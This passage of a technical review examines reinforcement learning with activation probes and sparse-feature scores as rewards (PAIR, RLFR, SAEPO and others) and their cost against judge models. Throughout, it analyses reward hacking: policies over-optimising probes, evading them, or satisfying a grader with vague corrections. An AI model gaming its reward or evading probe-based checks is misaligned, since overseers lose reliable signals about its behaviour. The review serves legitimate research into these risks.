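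The momentum reward raised success from 0.230 to 0.249 on GTA and from 0.415 to 0.450 on ToolBench. The size of the GTA gain is uncertain because the best run without momentum scored below 0.208 in a separate comparison in the appendix.

### How well the trained agents performed

Kim and colleagues compared 16 training methods, running each three times. For some of the probes, the table gives the AUROC on stored steps and the success rate, with standard deviation across runs, of the agents trained with those probes.

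| Reward | GTA: AUROC | GTA: success | ToolBench: AUROC | ToolBench: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcome only | – | 0.185 ± 0.055 | – | 0.388 ± 0.035 |
| GPT-4o-mini judge at each step | – | 0.239 ± 0.042 | – | 0.420 ± 0.028 |
| Last-token probe | 0.897 | 0.137 ± 0.060 | 0.765 | 0.384 ± 0.038 |
| Mean-pooled probe | 0.885 | 0.180 ± 0.060 | 0.737 | 0.392 ± 0.037 |
| Attention probe, all layers | 0.903 | 0.222 ± 0.046 | 0.777 | 0.361 ± 0.030 |
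| CoE-C | 0.749 | 0.172 ± 0.055 | 0.595 | 0.403 ± 0.034 |
| PAIR with momentum | 0.910 | 0.249 ± 0.042 | 0.813 | 0.450 ± 0.025 |

The last-token probe ranked a correct GTA step above an incorrect one about 90% of the time, yet the agent trained with its rewards succeeded less often than one that received no step rewards (0.137 against 0.185). With three runs each, that gap is only about one standard error, so the probe may have been useless rather than harmful. In either case, its high AUROC on stored steps did not produce a useful reward. The other two hidden-state probes also finished slightly below the outcome reward on GTA, and all three were about level with it on ToolBench.

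Prefix contamination would explain why good hidden-state probes make poor rewards, but not the whole table. The attention probes should have been more robust to errors, and on GTA they did produce better agents. On ToolBench, where solutions are longer and early mistakes can affect more later steps, the two attention probes produced worse agents than the outcome reward did. CoE-C, a score that needs no labels and tracks how hidden states change from layer to layer, had by far the lowest AUROC on ToolBench, yet it produced a better agent than any other probe except PAIR. Kim and colleagues attribute such reversals to the different errors in each benchmark. Whatever the cause, AUROC was a poor guide to which probe would work as a reward.

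PAIR had the highest average on both benchmarks. The GTA evidence is weak because only 53 tasks counted towards the score. One task is worth 0.019, so PAIR led the GPT-4o-mini judge by about half a task and the outcome reward by about three tasks, or 1.6 standard errors. The probes' test split had only 46 GTA tasks, so some of the 53 were probably used to fit the probes. ToolBench provides better evidence, with PAIR beating the outcome reward by 0.062 (about 2.5 standard errors) and the judge by 0.030 (about 1.4). Exact matching scored nearly every method close to zero on ToolBench, so GPT-4o-mini graded the answers against a reference answer and gave half marks for partly correct ones.

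Two choices probably inflated these figures. Kim and colleagues tested a checkpoint every 50 steps and reported the best of the ten. If an agent's true success rate stayed at 0.20 throughout and the ten tests on 53 tasks were independent, the best would score about 0.28 on average. Real checkpoints resemble one another, so the actual inflation is smaller, but it could still be as large as the differences between methods. They also tuned the learning rate, the KL penalty and the strength of the momentum bonus for PAIR on GTA, then used the same training settings for the other methods.

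The agents trained on GTA were also tested on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. PAIR again scored highest, and agents trained with attention-based rewards did better than those trained with hidden-state probes.

### Signs of reward hacking

No published curve shows PAIR's score and the agent's true success over the course of training, so its results can't establish whether the two diverged. Kim and colleagues report that higher learning rates pushed the probe's reward to its limits within the first 100 steps, and that success then fell sharply. They do not say whether the reward reached its upper or lower limit. If it was the upper one, the policy had over-optimised the probe.

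They settled on a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ and report that 500 steps at this rate were too few for the policy to learn to trick the probe. This result reflects how short and gentle the training was more than how robust the probe is. Each step used four rollouts of a single prompt, for a total of 2,000, and a KL penalty kept the policy close to its starting point.

Even at such low rates, longer training did not reliably help. In nine runs with different settings, the best checkpoint came at step 50 three times and never at step 500. This pattern fits over-optimisation, but chance could also produce it. If each of the ten checkpoints were equally likely to be the best, there would be about a 39% probability that step 500 was not the best in any of the nine runs.

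### Activations as a supplement to a verifier

PAIR replaces the check on the final answer. Han, Shan and colleagues (2026) take a more cautious approach in *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think*, keeping a verifier and using activations only to add detail. They trained a network with about 46 million parameters to score maths solutions from the policy's hidden states and attention, and they use the score to adjust the advantage that comes from the verifier. They update the network periodically on new rollouts because the policy's attention patterns drift, whereas PAIR's probes stay fixed. Adding the network to three training algorithms raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by 2.88 percentage points on average.

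In Han and colleagues' tests on single-answer maths problems, hidden states supplied nearly all of the usable information, and attention added little. With a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, their network ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one 78.6% of the time, and 62.5% of the time when they shuffled the attention data, but they had explicitly trained it to react to disturbed attention. A version without that training scored 76.4%, and 76.2% with shuffled attention. Attention may matter more after an agent's mistakes, which is where PAIR relies on it.

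*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) gives the probe a smaller role. Its method, *POISE*, takes rewards from a verifier and uses the probe to predict the current policy's average reward on each prompt. Training then compares each rollout's reward with that prediction as a baseline.

### Rewards from sparse features

In a less formal experiment, documented in the Hugging Face model notes for *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18*, Vicentino (2026) tested whether the raw activations are the problem. The experiment uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few patterns, called features. This one turns 2,560 activations into 40,960 features, of which only about 128 are active at any token. A sparse feature is more likely to correspond to one recognisable thing than a single activation, which often helps represent many unrelated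 things.

Vicentino looked for features whose average activity differed most between right and wrong answers to grade-school maths problems, and kept ten "helpful" and ten "harmful" ones. The reward added their activity to the verifier's verdict:

reward = verdict + 0.1 × (helpful activity − harmful activity)

According to the notes, the search covered 50 answers, only six of them wrong, which is a small sample for picking 20 features out of 40,960. Still, the resulting score had a rank correlation of 0.54 with correctness on 100 other questions. For comparison, Vicentino also subtracted the average activations for wrong answers from the average for right answers, and measured how closely a new answer's activations pointed in the direction of that difference. This is essentially a simple linear probe, and its correlation was 0.51.

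In reinforcement learning, three policies trained for 100 steps from the same model, which solved 64 of 100 test questions. The policy rewarded on the verdict alone ended up solving 74. The one that also used the sparse features solved 76, and the one that also used the raw direction solved only 65. Vicentino concludes that the raw direction mixes correctness with difficulty, length and style, and that the sparse features filter these out.

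That is possible, but the experiment can't isolate it. The sparse features came from layer 18 and the raw direction from layer 13, and the two scores had different scales but the same weight of 0.1. Each policy had one run. The features beat the verdict alone by two questions, which is well within the noise. The raw direction's failure is more notable because it is another case where a score predicted correctness on stored answers but trained a poor policy.

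A longer run applied the feature reward at every token and raised accuracy on 500 questions from 64% to 83%. It used 7,500 training questions, up from 500 in the earlier comparison. There was no matching run with the verdict alone, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the features. The first 232 steps brought no improvement, and Vicentino then tripled the learning rate. After that, the feature score rose from −0.02 to a peak of 0.58, and the success rate during training rose from about 0.55 to 0.75.

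Vicentino treats the rising feature score as evidence that the features drove the improvement, but the score would probably rise in any policy that was getting better at maths, because these features are more active in correct answers. The simultaneous rise in feature score and accuracy suggests that the policy was not increasing its feature reward at the expense of correct answers, though the reward also included the verdict, which discouraged this throughout.

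The notes also report a test for reward hacking, using 50 prompts that invited behaviour such as endless repetition or empty reasoning phrases. The number of hacked responses went from two to four (4% to 8%), which is too few to show a change in either direction. The features had been chosen on plain question-and-answer text, and when training used a chat format instead, the feature score stayed negative for 200 steps. A change in format unrelated to answer quality can therefore stop a fixed scorer from working.

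Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEPO*, avoid choosing the good features in advance. They also freeze a sparse autoencoder, but for each question they let the verifier sort the current rollouts into correct and incorrect ones. They then compare the features of each token with those in the other rollouts:

token score = ρ × (similarity to correct rollouts − similarity to incorrect rollouts)

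The factor ρ is 1 when half the rollouts are correct and shrinks as the split becomes uneven. The method normalises this score and adds it to the usual advantage. In tests with three models, the method raised average accuracy by up to 6.63% on maths and 5.57% on code compared with the same algorithms without it. This is stronger evidence that sparse features can help assign credit within an answer. But the method needs fresh verdicts for every question, so it can't replace a verifier where none exists.

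## Scoring the policy's text with a frozen copy of the model

PAIR's probes read a policy that changes as it trains. RLFR (Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards) instead reads a frozen copy of the starting model as it processes the policy's text, so the policy can raise its reward only by writing something different. Prasad and colleagues report that RLFR reduced hallucinations, false claims that a model states as fact, by 58% in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. Only 10 of those percentage points come from changes in the policy's own writing, and the other 48 require probes that keep running after training.

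### Labels and probes

The prompts came from LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 questions that call for long, detailed answers on subjects such as medicine, law and biography. The untrained Gemma wrote four answers to each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, then listed every checkable claim and looked each one up twice with web search. If the two verdicts disagreed, the claim was labeled as having insufficient information. Of nearly five million claims, Gemini judged 65% true and 23% false, and could not settle the other 12%.

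Gemma was then prompted to maintain, correct or retract each of the 1.14 million false claims in a short passage continuing the answer, and was told that a grader had flagged the claim. It maintained 39% of the false claims, and only 15% of its attempted corrections fixed the error. Its retractions succeeded 69% of the time. Retracting is easier because it only requires naming the doubtful claim and withdrawing it.

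Prasad and colleagues fitted four probes to these labels:

| Probe | What it predicts | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | Whether a token belongs to the same claim as the one before | Four-layer transformer |
| Classification | Whether a claim is false | Attention probe |
| Correction | Whether a correction succeeded | Attention probe |
| Retraction | Whether a retraction succeeded | Attention probe |

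All four use attention, so none is strictly linear. The last three are fairly close, however. Each head of an attention probe works like a pair of linear probes, one deciding how much each token matters and the other scoring it:

score = Σ aₜ (v · hₜ), where aₜ = exp(k · hₜ) / Σₛ exp(k · hₛ)

Here hₜ is the normalised activation vector of token t, k and v are weight vectors that stay fixed after fitting, and the sum over s covers all the tokens. The attention weights, aₜ, add up to 1. If they were all equal, this would be a linear probe on the average activations. Because they vary with the text, the probe can put most of the weight on the date or name that determines whether a correction is right.

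This flexibility requires more weights. The correction probe has 32 heads and distinguishes five outcomes, giving it roughly 740,000 effective weights, against 3,840 for a linear probe at the same layer. It was trained on 489,260 graded corrections, whereas Xie and colleagues used 500 labelled answers to fit the linear probes for their reinforcement learning. RLFR is therefore only indirect evidence about linear probes, which might be less accurate on corrections or have different weaknesses.

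### From a flagged claim to a reward

In each round of training, the policy writes long answers, and the frozen copy processes them. The first two probes pick out claims that are at least 70% likely to be false. For each claim, the policy writes 32 responses, which Prasad and colleagues call interventions, in a separate context. In one example, the policy wrote that the European Commission blocked a merger of Siemens' and Alstom's rail businesses in 2005. In its intervention, it wrote that it was not aware of a blocked deal in that year and that the user should check the source. The decision came in 2019, so Gemini accepted this as a good retraction.

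The frozen copy then reads each intervention, and the correction or retraction probe scores it. The same frozen model also acts as a judge, answering simple questions about how the intervention reads. Prasad and colleagues describe the reward as a product of legibility, substance and the probe's score. In detail, the rules are:

- An illegible, badly formatted or overlong intervention gets −0.2.
- An intervention gets 0 if it is too vague, mentions the grading set-up, or does something other than what it announced.
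- Any other correction gets the probe's estimate of its chance of success, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. If a stricter check finds the replacement claim too vague, the upper limit is 0.65.
- Any other retraction gets the probe's estimate minus a penalty, λ, limited to the same range and then multiplied by 0.65.

The penalty λ stops the policy from retracting everything. Prasad and colleagues wanted 60 corrections for every 40 retractions, so they started λ at 0 and adjusted it at each step:

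new λ = λ + 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4)

If 70% of the interventions are retractions, λ rises by 0.06. When λ is 0, a retraction that the probe rates at 0.9 earns a reward of 0.59. When λ reaches 0.3, the same retraction earns 0.39, and a correction with only a 40% estimated chance of success earns a slightly higher reward.

The effect shows up clearly in Gemini's grades. These are averages over three random seeds, as shares of the false claims that the probes caught:

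| Training step | Corrected | Retracted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 13% |
| 60 | 3% | 50% |
| 96 | 10% | 21% |
| 180 | 12% | 32% |
| 300 | 13% | 43% |
| 360 | 17% | 36% |

The policy first learned to retract, which was the easy skill, and then moved towards corrections as the penalty took effect. Its total success rate at the end was about the same as at step 60. Learning to retract did not reduce the number of false claims in its ordinary writing, which was 17.5 per answer at both step 0 and step 60. That number began to fall only after that, as corrections improved, and reached 15.8 by step 360.

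Each of the 360 steps used 32,768 interventions, for a total of 11.8 million. Like GRPO, the update compares each intervention's score with the average of the 32 for the same claim, but it divides the difference by the standard deviation of the whole batch. A group with almost identical scores therefore has little influence. This avoids magnifying noise, which may have spoiled Xie and colleagues' run with the 8B probe. A KL penalty keeps the policy near a reference model, but Prasad and colleagues replaced the reference with the current policy every 192 steps, so the penalty only loosely limited how far the policy could drift.

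The rules don't reward maintaining a claim. About one in eight of the claims that the probes flagged was true and should have been maintained. The untrained model maintained these true claims 37% of the time, but the trained policy almost never did. It had learned to correct or retract whatever the probes flagged. The reward probes could not discourage this, because every intervention in their training data concerned a false claim.

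### What makes up the 58%

To measure hallucinations, Gemini checked the answers to 999 reserved questions. The probes kept running during this test. In the main version, whenever they flagged a claim, the policy's intervention went into the answer straight after it, and the policy continued writing from there. In the other version, the interventions stayed outside the answer. The averages from Prasad and colleagues' full results give these counts per answer:

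| Setup | False claims written | Left after interventions | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no interventions | 17.5 | – | – |
| Untrained, inserted interventions | 13.0 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained, no interventions | 15.8 | – | 10% |
| Trained, separate interventions | 15.8 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained, inserted interventions | 9.7 | 7.6 | 57% |
| Trained, inserted, best of 32 | 9.6 | 7.4 | 58% |

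The 58% reduction has three parts. Training alone lowered the number of false claims per answer from 17.5 to 15.8, or by 10 percentage points. Inserting interventions lowered it to 9.6, adding 35 points, because the policy made fewer mistakes in the text that followed. The last 13 points come from the claims the interventions addressed directly. The probes detected 5.4 of the remaining false claims, and the interventions resolved 3.1 of those but wrongly challenged 0.9 true ones, for a net reduction of 2.2.

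Calling all 3.1 claims "resolved" overstates the result, because only 1.2 of them were successfully corrected. The other 1.9 stayed in the answer, followed by a statement that the model could not vouch for them. That statement is useful to a careful reader, but the answer still contains the error.

The untrained model is the fairest comparison, because it had the same probes and the same procedure for inserting text. It reached 31%, so reinforcement learning with the probes as rewards added about 26 points. Best-of-32 sampling added only one or two points. In this method, the policy writes 32 interventions, takes a majority vote on the action and keeps the intervention with the highest probe score.

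Ordinary fine-tuning achieved less than reinforcement learning. Prasad and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on the correction and retraction data, apparently using only the roughly 176,000 successful examples. The resulting model reduced hallucinations by 39% with inserted interventions, but its own writing did not improve. The comparison used one seed and far fewer examples than the 11.8 million interventions in reinforcement learning, but it suggests that training against the probes taught the policy something it did not learn by copying good examples.

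The reason inserted interventions prevent so many later errors is less clear. Prasad and colleagues suggest that stopping an early mistake also stops others that would have built on it, and that the model answers more carefully when its own corrections are in context. A test with neutral insertions, such as a bare remark that the model is checking its work, would help distinguish these explanations. The model's own interventions can also make later text worse. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken intervention near the start disrupted everything after it. In an answer about a real Supreme Court case, *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the policy wrote that it did not know of any such case, then alternated between discussing it and retracting what it had written.

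### Checks for reward hacking

The best evidence against wholesale reward hacking is that the policy got better grades from Gemini, which could look up each fact. With a single sample, the share of caught false claims that the policy properly corrected or retracted rose from 17% to 52%. If the policy had mainly learned to write text that fools the probes, Gemini should have rejected most of that text.

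Training barely changed the number of checkable claims in the policy's ordinary answers, from 63.6 per answer to 63.4, so saying less doesn't explain the drop in false claims. With interventions inserted, the number of checkable claims fell 7%, to about 59, while the number of false claims fell 45%. However, these counts don't show how many claims Gemini could not settle. The untrained model made about 7.5 such claims per answer in the training data, so a modest shift from false claims to uncheckable ones could account for some of the 10-point improvement in the policy's own writing.

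In a blind comparison, Gemini chose the trained policy's answer in 508 of 999 cases (50.9%). Prasad and colleagues take this as a sign that the style had not changed. But Gemini also had web search and instructions to consider accuracy, and it still did not clearly favor answers with 10% fewer false claims, so the test may also miss small losses in quality.

Most benchmark scores moved by a point or less. The exception was MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, where accuracy fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. If the evaluation used all of its roughly 14,000 questions, this drop is more than sampling noise. We can conclude little from the maths results, because the evaluation software scored the untrained model at 23.3% on a benchmark where Google reports 83.8%.

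These checks are good for finding side effects, but they can't detect a policy exploiting the probes, because the reward applied only to interventions, which averaged about 180 tokens in training sequences of about 3,500. Prasad and colleagues measured a low KL divergence, around 0.01 to 0.02 per token, but this can't detect exploitation either. It shows that the policy's long answers had barely changed, but they report no figure for the interventions, where any exploitation would occur.

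The check that bears most directly on the reward probes compared two ways of running them. Prasad and colleagues used the probes to choose the best of 32 interventions, first reading the trained policy's own activations and then the frozen model's. The chosen interventions were equally good:

| Activations read | Corrected | Retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | 22.9% | 32.4% |
| Frozen copy | 22.7% | 32.7% |

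This is practical because users of the trained policy don't need to keep a second model in memory. It is also evidence that 360 steps of training did not much alter how the policy represents a good intervention. But the test is weak, because choosing among 32 interventions made little difference after training. It raised the success rate from 17% to 31% before training but only from 52% to 55% afterwards, so even a badly damaged probe might have done nearly as well.

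The benefit may have shrunk because the trained policy's 32 attempts had become so similar that they were about equally good. Alternatively, the policy may have already learned everything it could from the probes, so that the remaining differences in score no longer tracked quality, which would be an early sign of over-optimisation. The probes' average score for the trained policy's interventions would help to distinguish these explanations. An average near 0.5 would mean the probes were still roughly right, since the policy succeeded about half the time. An average near the upper limit of 0.95 would mean they were giving high scores to many failures, as Xie and colleagues' 8B probe did. Prasad and colleagues publish neither this average nor a curve of the reward during training.

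### One grader for the labels and the results

Gemini produced the labels used to train the probes, and it graded the final policy with the same prompts and tools. As with GPT-4o in Xie and colleagues' experiment, Gemini's leniency could therefore have inflated the final grades. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, repeating the web searches, but they don't report how often they disagreed with Gemini.

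Two of the randomly chosen examples show one way the grading may be too lenient. In one, the policy had invented a car crash on a named highway to illustrate severe blood loss. It corrected this by saying that low blood volume typically comes from conditions such as severe internal bleeding or dehydration, not from a particular accident. In the other, it replaced an invented 2010 study with a statement that numerous studies support the general point. Gemini graded both as fixed. Both corrections are true, but a policy could earn a lot of reward by denying specific claims and substituting safe generalities. The judge's stricter check was supposed to cap the reward for this.

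In one example, a probe made a clear mistake. The policy invented details about *Eisner v. Macomber*, a foundational Supreme Court decision, then retracted the whole case and said that it did not seem to exist in tax law. The retraction came from the best-of-32 runs, so the retraction probe had rated it above every other retraction in the sample. Gemini marked it as wrong, which shows that the final grades catch some errors that the probes miss.

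Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, argued on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* in March 2026 (episode "Don't Fight Backprop") that the policy could hardly have learned to deceive Gemini too, because it would need to predict what a smarter model would find by searching the web. This is persuasive for plain factual errors, such as a wrong date, but less so for vague corrections, where the policy only has to learn what kind of answer Gemini accepts.

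### Was the behaviour easier to learn than the exploit?

Prasad and colleagues conclude that it was easier for the policy to learn the intended behaviour than to evade the probe. In its own summary of the work, Goodfire says instead that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations. The experiment doesn't really test this second claim, because a frozen copy of the model read the text and the policy got no reward for changing its own representations. The alternative to learning the intended behaviour was to write poor interventions that the probes would score highly.

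The untrained model handled only 17% of the caught claims properly, so the policy had a lot of room for honest improvement and achieved much of it. This does not show that exploits were hard to find. Training usually favors whatever raises the reward fastest, so exploits become more likely once the honest gains run out.

The run ended at about the point where over-optimisation might have started. Between steps 300 and 360, the number of false claims in the policy's ordinary writing rose from about 15.5 to 15.8, and the share of caught claims it resolved fell from 56% to 52%. Neither change is good evidence of over-optimisation, because the first is small enough to be noise and the second may only reflect the shift from easy retractions to harder corrections. But the improvement had largely stopped, apart from the rising share of successful corrections. Prasad and colleagues accept that further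 optimisation could change the outcome.

McGrath said that when they pushed the training harder, the model became "a bit incoherent and silly", and they stopped before they had seen it subvert the probe. He offered this as mildly reassuring. It would be more reassuring if he had said what the reward was doing at the time. If the reward had collapsed along with the text, the training was simply unstable. If the reward was still rising, this was over-optimisation by definition, even if the probes were still accurate about the facts. In that case the failure would lie partly with the judge that was supposed to penalise illegible text, which was itself a frozen model that the policy could learn to satisfy.

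Goodfire has remained cautious. In the March interview, McGrath advised against using such methods on frontier models yet, and his colleague Dan Balsam said he would not use them to make a model less deceptive. Later in 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview about Goodfire's newly launched research platform, Silico, Balsam said of training against probes that "sometimes it evades the probe, and sometimes it doesn't". He thought the methods might work with direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers, but still fail in very long reinforcement learning. He also said that Goodfire had used reward shaping successfully on models with up to a trillion parameters, but gave no results to compare with RLFR's.

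### A linear scorer on a frozen Qwen model

On a much smaller scale, kalomaze's *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness* trained Qwen3-8B with a strictly linear scorer to stop the model from inventing facts about people who don't exist. For prompts about made-up researchers, the preferred answer expressed doubt and the rejected one described the person as if they were real. For prompts about famous researchers, the labels were reversed so that the scorer could not simply reward doubt.

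The scorer reads one token's activations at one layer of the frozen model. It multiplies them by a matrix of about 16 million weights, adds up the results and scales the total by 0.01. Since these steps only multiply and add, they are equivalent to a single weight vector of 4,096 numbers, w · h. According to kalomaze, fitting such a vector directly did not work reliably, although the two forms can express exactly the same scores. The fitting used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to learn from preferences:

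probability that answer A is preferred to answer B = σ(score of A − score of B)

The scorer ranked every pair in the contrastive dataset correctly, but the first attempts at reinforcement learning failed, and the model became more likely to deny knowing real people. The two kinds of prompt were unbalanced, and the reward rose with the score without limit. Bradley–Terry fitting uses only differences between scores, so it sets no sensible maximum. In the dataset, good answers averaged 2.08 for real people and 1.88 for invented people. A policy that pushes its scores far above these averages is in a range where the scorer had no training examples.

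kalomaze then balanced the prompts and rewarded the policy for matching the spread of scores that the preferred answers had received. Over about 300 steps, the model learned to question the invented researchers while still answering questions about the real ones. Because both changes came together, it is unclear which one mattered more, and the results are curves from a single successful run without an outside grader as thorough as Gemini.

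The failed attempts resemble the RLFR policy's tendency to retract references to real court cases, but the possible fixes differ. kalomaze's scorer was trained on examples in which the model wrongly said it didn't know, so it could penalise that behaviour once the prompts and the target were right. RLFR's reward probes were trained without examples of true claims that the policy should have defended, and capping their scores at 0.95 could not add any.

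## What a probe saves compared with a judge model

In published comparisons, a fixed probe is about 10 to 2,500 times more efficient per score than a judge model, but the comparisons measure different things. Most leave out the cost of the labels, and the largest ratios are a poor guide to how much faster or cheaper a whole training run becomes.

### Setup cost and break-even

A probe has a one-time cost, F, for collecting labels and fitting the weights, and then a small cost, c, for each output or step it scores. A judge needs little setup but costs more per score, j. After N scores:

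probe total = F + N × c

judge total = N × j

The totals are equal when N = F / (j − c), and every score after that saves j − c.

The judge that the probe replaces often supplies the labels, in which case F is roughly the number of labelled outputs times j. Since c is usually much smaller than j, the probe then gives a net saving once training has scored about as many outputs as the researchers labelled.

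Xie and colleagues paid about $2.43 for GPT-4o to label the 500 answers used to build their reward probe, or about half a cent per answer. Their policy generated 6,400 answers in each pass through its training questions. Grading one pass with GPT-4o at the same price would have cost about $31, so the probe recovered its labeling cost less than a tenth of the way through the first pass. Both sums are so small that cost alone was hardly a reason to avoid GPT-4o in this experiment.

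Kim and colleagues fitted PAIR's two probes in about 30 seconds on one CPU. Researchers can also reuse the probes whenever they repeat a run or change the training settings, without refitting them.

### Three prices for a score

Scoring takes the least compute when the probe reads a live backbone, meaning the policy itself, because the policy has already computed the activations while writing and the probe only has to multiply and add. Kim and colleagues report that this takes about 0.1 milliseconds per step for one probe and 0.2 for PAIR's two, on a single A6000 graphics card with a seven-billion-parameter policy.

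With a frozen backbone, a second model has to process the text before the probe can score it. It can process all the tokens at once, which is much faster than generating them, but the text still has to pass through every layer up to the one the probe uses. Some reward methods run the policy once more over a known correct answer, which Kim and colleagues estimate takes 30 to 50 milliseconds per step. That is a reasonable guide to the time needed for one extra pass through a model of this size. A design may need several passes per output. For example, Xie and colleagues' probe uses a separate prompt for each criterion, so an answer with eight criteria takes eight passes.

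Training may already include part of this computation, because a KL penalty usually requires running the starting model on every rollout. A probe fitted to that model could use the activations from the same pass with almost no extra computation, provided that the probe needs no special prompt.

A judge that writes its verdict takes the most compute, because it produces one token at a time and each token requires another pass through the model. Kim and colleagues assume a call to GPT-4o-mini takes about 500 milliseconds. Web search adds a fee, and Prasad and colleagues cite a price of $35 per thousand search requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

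Comparing a judge model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" takes one forward pass and doesn't require the judge to generate text. A frozen-backbone probe on the same model also takes one pass, so its advantage over this kind of judge is accuracy, not lower compute.

### What the published comparisons cover

| Comparison | Probe | Judge | Ratio | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, 20,000 steps | About 4 seconds | 2.8 hours | 2,500 | Estimated scoring time |
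| PAIR, 770,000 steps | 2.5 minutes | 107 hours | 2,500 | Estimated scoring time |
| Rubric probe | 2.33 hours | 24.98 hours | 10.7 | Measured judging time, summed over parallel calls |
| RLFR, 300 updates | $3,818 | $344,064 | 90 | Computing rewards, against search fees |

Kim and colleagues calculated the judge's hours by multiplying the number of calls by 500 milliseconds. The 20,000 steps are the maximum for one of their own runs, and the 770,000 come from a larger configuration they describe as typical of production. They report the judge's time in GPU-hours, but GPT-4o-mini runs on OpenAI's machines, and a training program can send it many requests at once. With 100 simultaneous calls, the 107 hours would fall to about one hour of waiting. The fee would stay the same, and it is the more meaningful cost for a commercial judge, but they give no figure in dollars.

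It also leaves out PAIR's setup. For ToolBench, GPT-4o-mini rewrote one step in each of 800 solutions, and the backbone then read 1,600 solutions. If a rewriting call takes as long as a judging call and the backbone reads a solution in 40 milliseconds, rewriting takes 400 seconds and reading takes 64, in addition to the 30 seconds of fitting. Judging about 1,000 steps would take the same total time, and that is 5% of the longest possible run. PAIR would still make up this time early, as long as researchers already have the original solutions.

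The rubric comparison is more solid because Xie and colleagues timed two training runs. However, the probe read a model with 1.7 billion parameters, while the judge that wrote verdicts had eight billion. With nearly five times as many parameters, the judge needs roughly five times the computation per token, so model size could account for much of the 10.7-fold difference. The comparison is still useful to a developer choosing a reward, because the small model's written verdicts were too inaccurate to be a serious alternative.

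### The bill for RLFR

RLFR scored 32,768 interventions per update, or 9.8 million over 300 updates. Prasad and colleagues estimated that Gemini's search fee for that many interventions would be $344,064, at 3.5 cents each. They logged 12.43 hours of reward computation with the probe on 128 H200 processors, which cost $3,818 at $2.40 per processor-hour, or about 0.04 cents per intervention.

This comparison favours Gemini in some ways. It leaves out the fee for the text Gemini reads and writes, and it treats every graded intervention as used, although RLFR discards some. The $3,818 also covers the frozen Gemma model's written judgements as well as the probes.

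The comparison inflates the cost of using Gemini by assuming a new search for every intervention. The policy wrote 32 interventions for each false claim, and all 32 concern the same fact. One search per claim would have cost $10,752 in total, less than three times as much as the probes. The real figure would be higher, because fees for text would make up more of the bill and a correction that introduces a new fact might need its own search. Still, much of the 90-fold saving depends on assuming a separate search for each intervention.

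The largest cost this comparison leaves out is labeling. Before training, Gemini used web search to check almost five million claims twice, in batches of ten, and to grade about 659,000 interventions. At the same search fee, and assuming one request per batch, checking the claims would have cost about $35,000 and grading the interventions about $23,000. The one-time total of $58,000 is 15 times what the rewards cost during training.

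Applying the break-even formula,

N = $58,000 / ($0.035 − $0.0004) ≈ 1.7 million interventions

RLFR reached this number after about 51 of its 360 updates. Including labels, the first 300 updates cost about $62,000 with probes and $344,000 with Gemini, which is less than six times as much. Prasad and colleagues used three random seeds, and reusing one set of labels for three runs would raise the ratio to about 15.

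The claim labels arguably do not belong in this sum, because they were used to train the probes that find false claims, and a developer using Gemini as the reward would also need a way to find those claims. If only the $23,000 for graded interventions counts, the break-even point comes after about 20 updates.

On Goodfire's web page, Prasad and colleagues put the cost at roughly $2,500 for about 360 updates, and say that the same budget would pay for only three to five updates with Gemini as the judge. They describe this as the cost of training but don't itemise it, whereas the paper's $3,818 covers only the computation of rewards, for 300 updates. A complete run can't cost less than its own rewards at the same processor price, so the two figures must come from different runs or prices. The paper's figure is safer to use because the paper includes the calculation. Both sources give a similar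 ratio between the costs of the two methods, and the web page's figures imply that the probe is 72 to 120 times cheaper than Gemini.

### Why the whole run speeds up less

A probe makes scoring cheaper, but the policy still has to write its rollouts and the training algorithm still has to update the weights. If judging takes up a share s of a run's time, and a probe is k times faster, then

speed-up of the whole run = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

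If judging takes a quarter of the time, even an instant probe speeds up the run by only a third.

In Xie and colleagues' runs, the probe cut judging time by a factor of 10.7, but the whole run was only 1.26 times faster, taking 8 hours 52 minutes instead of 11 hours 12 minutes. The written verdicts had taken almost 25 hours of judging time, which fit within an 11-hour run because many calls ran in parallel. The formula implies that judging held up that run for about 23% of its length, so no probe could have made it more than 1.3 times faster.

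Wang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization*, measured a similar effect by adding a judge to a run that had none. They trained a policy to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several rounds. They used OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B to judge whether each round had found something new and relevant and whether the reasoning was sound. Training took 8.8 hours on four GPUs without the judge and 11.7 hours on five with it.

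Wang and colleagues report that the judge model increases elapsed time by 33%, which they consider manageable. Because it also requires a fifth GPU, it increases GPU-hours by 66%, from 35.2 to 58.5. Replacing the judge with a probe that required no computation would therefore shorten the run by at most a quarter, but could reduce GPU-hours by up to 40%.

PAIR's ratio of 2,500 also shrinks when the time to generate rollouts is included. Kim and colleagues estimate that a complete rollout takes 5 to 25 seconds, so the 2,000 rollouts in one of their runs would take 2.8 to 13.9 hours. Judging every step would add at most 2.8 hours, even with one call at a time. By these figures, replacing the judge with PAIR would make the run 1.2 to 2 times as fast, and including the time for weight updates would reduce that speedup further.

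If Gemini had supplied the rewards, judging would have accounted for most of RLFR's cost. Assuming everything else in the run cost about $11,500, three times as much as the probe rewards, Gemini's search fees would have made up 97% of the bill. Switching to probes would then have cut the bill by a factor of 23, not counting the cost of the labels. Probes save the most when outputs are quick to produce but slow to check, as in RLFR, where the interventions were short but checking them required looking up facts. A search agent takes much longer to produce each rollout, with up to ten rounds of writing and searching, so a short verdict on each round adds relatively little.

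### Access to activations, and storage

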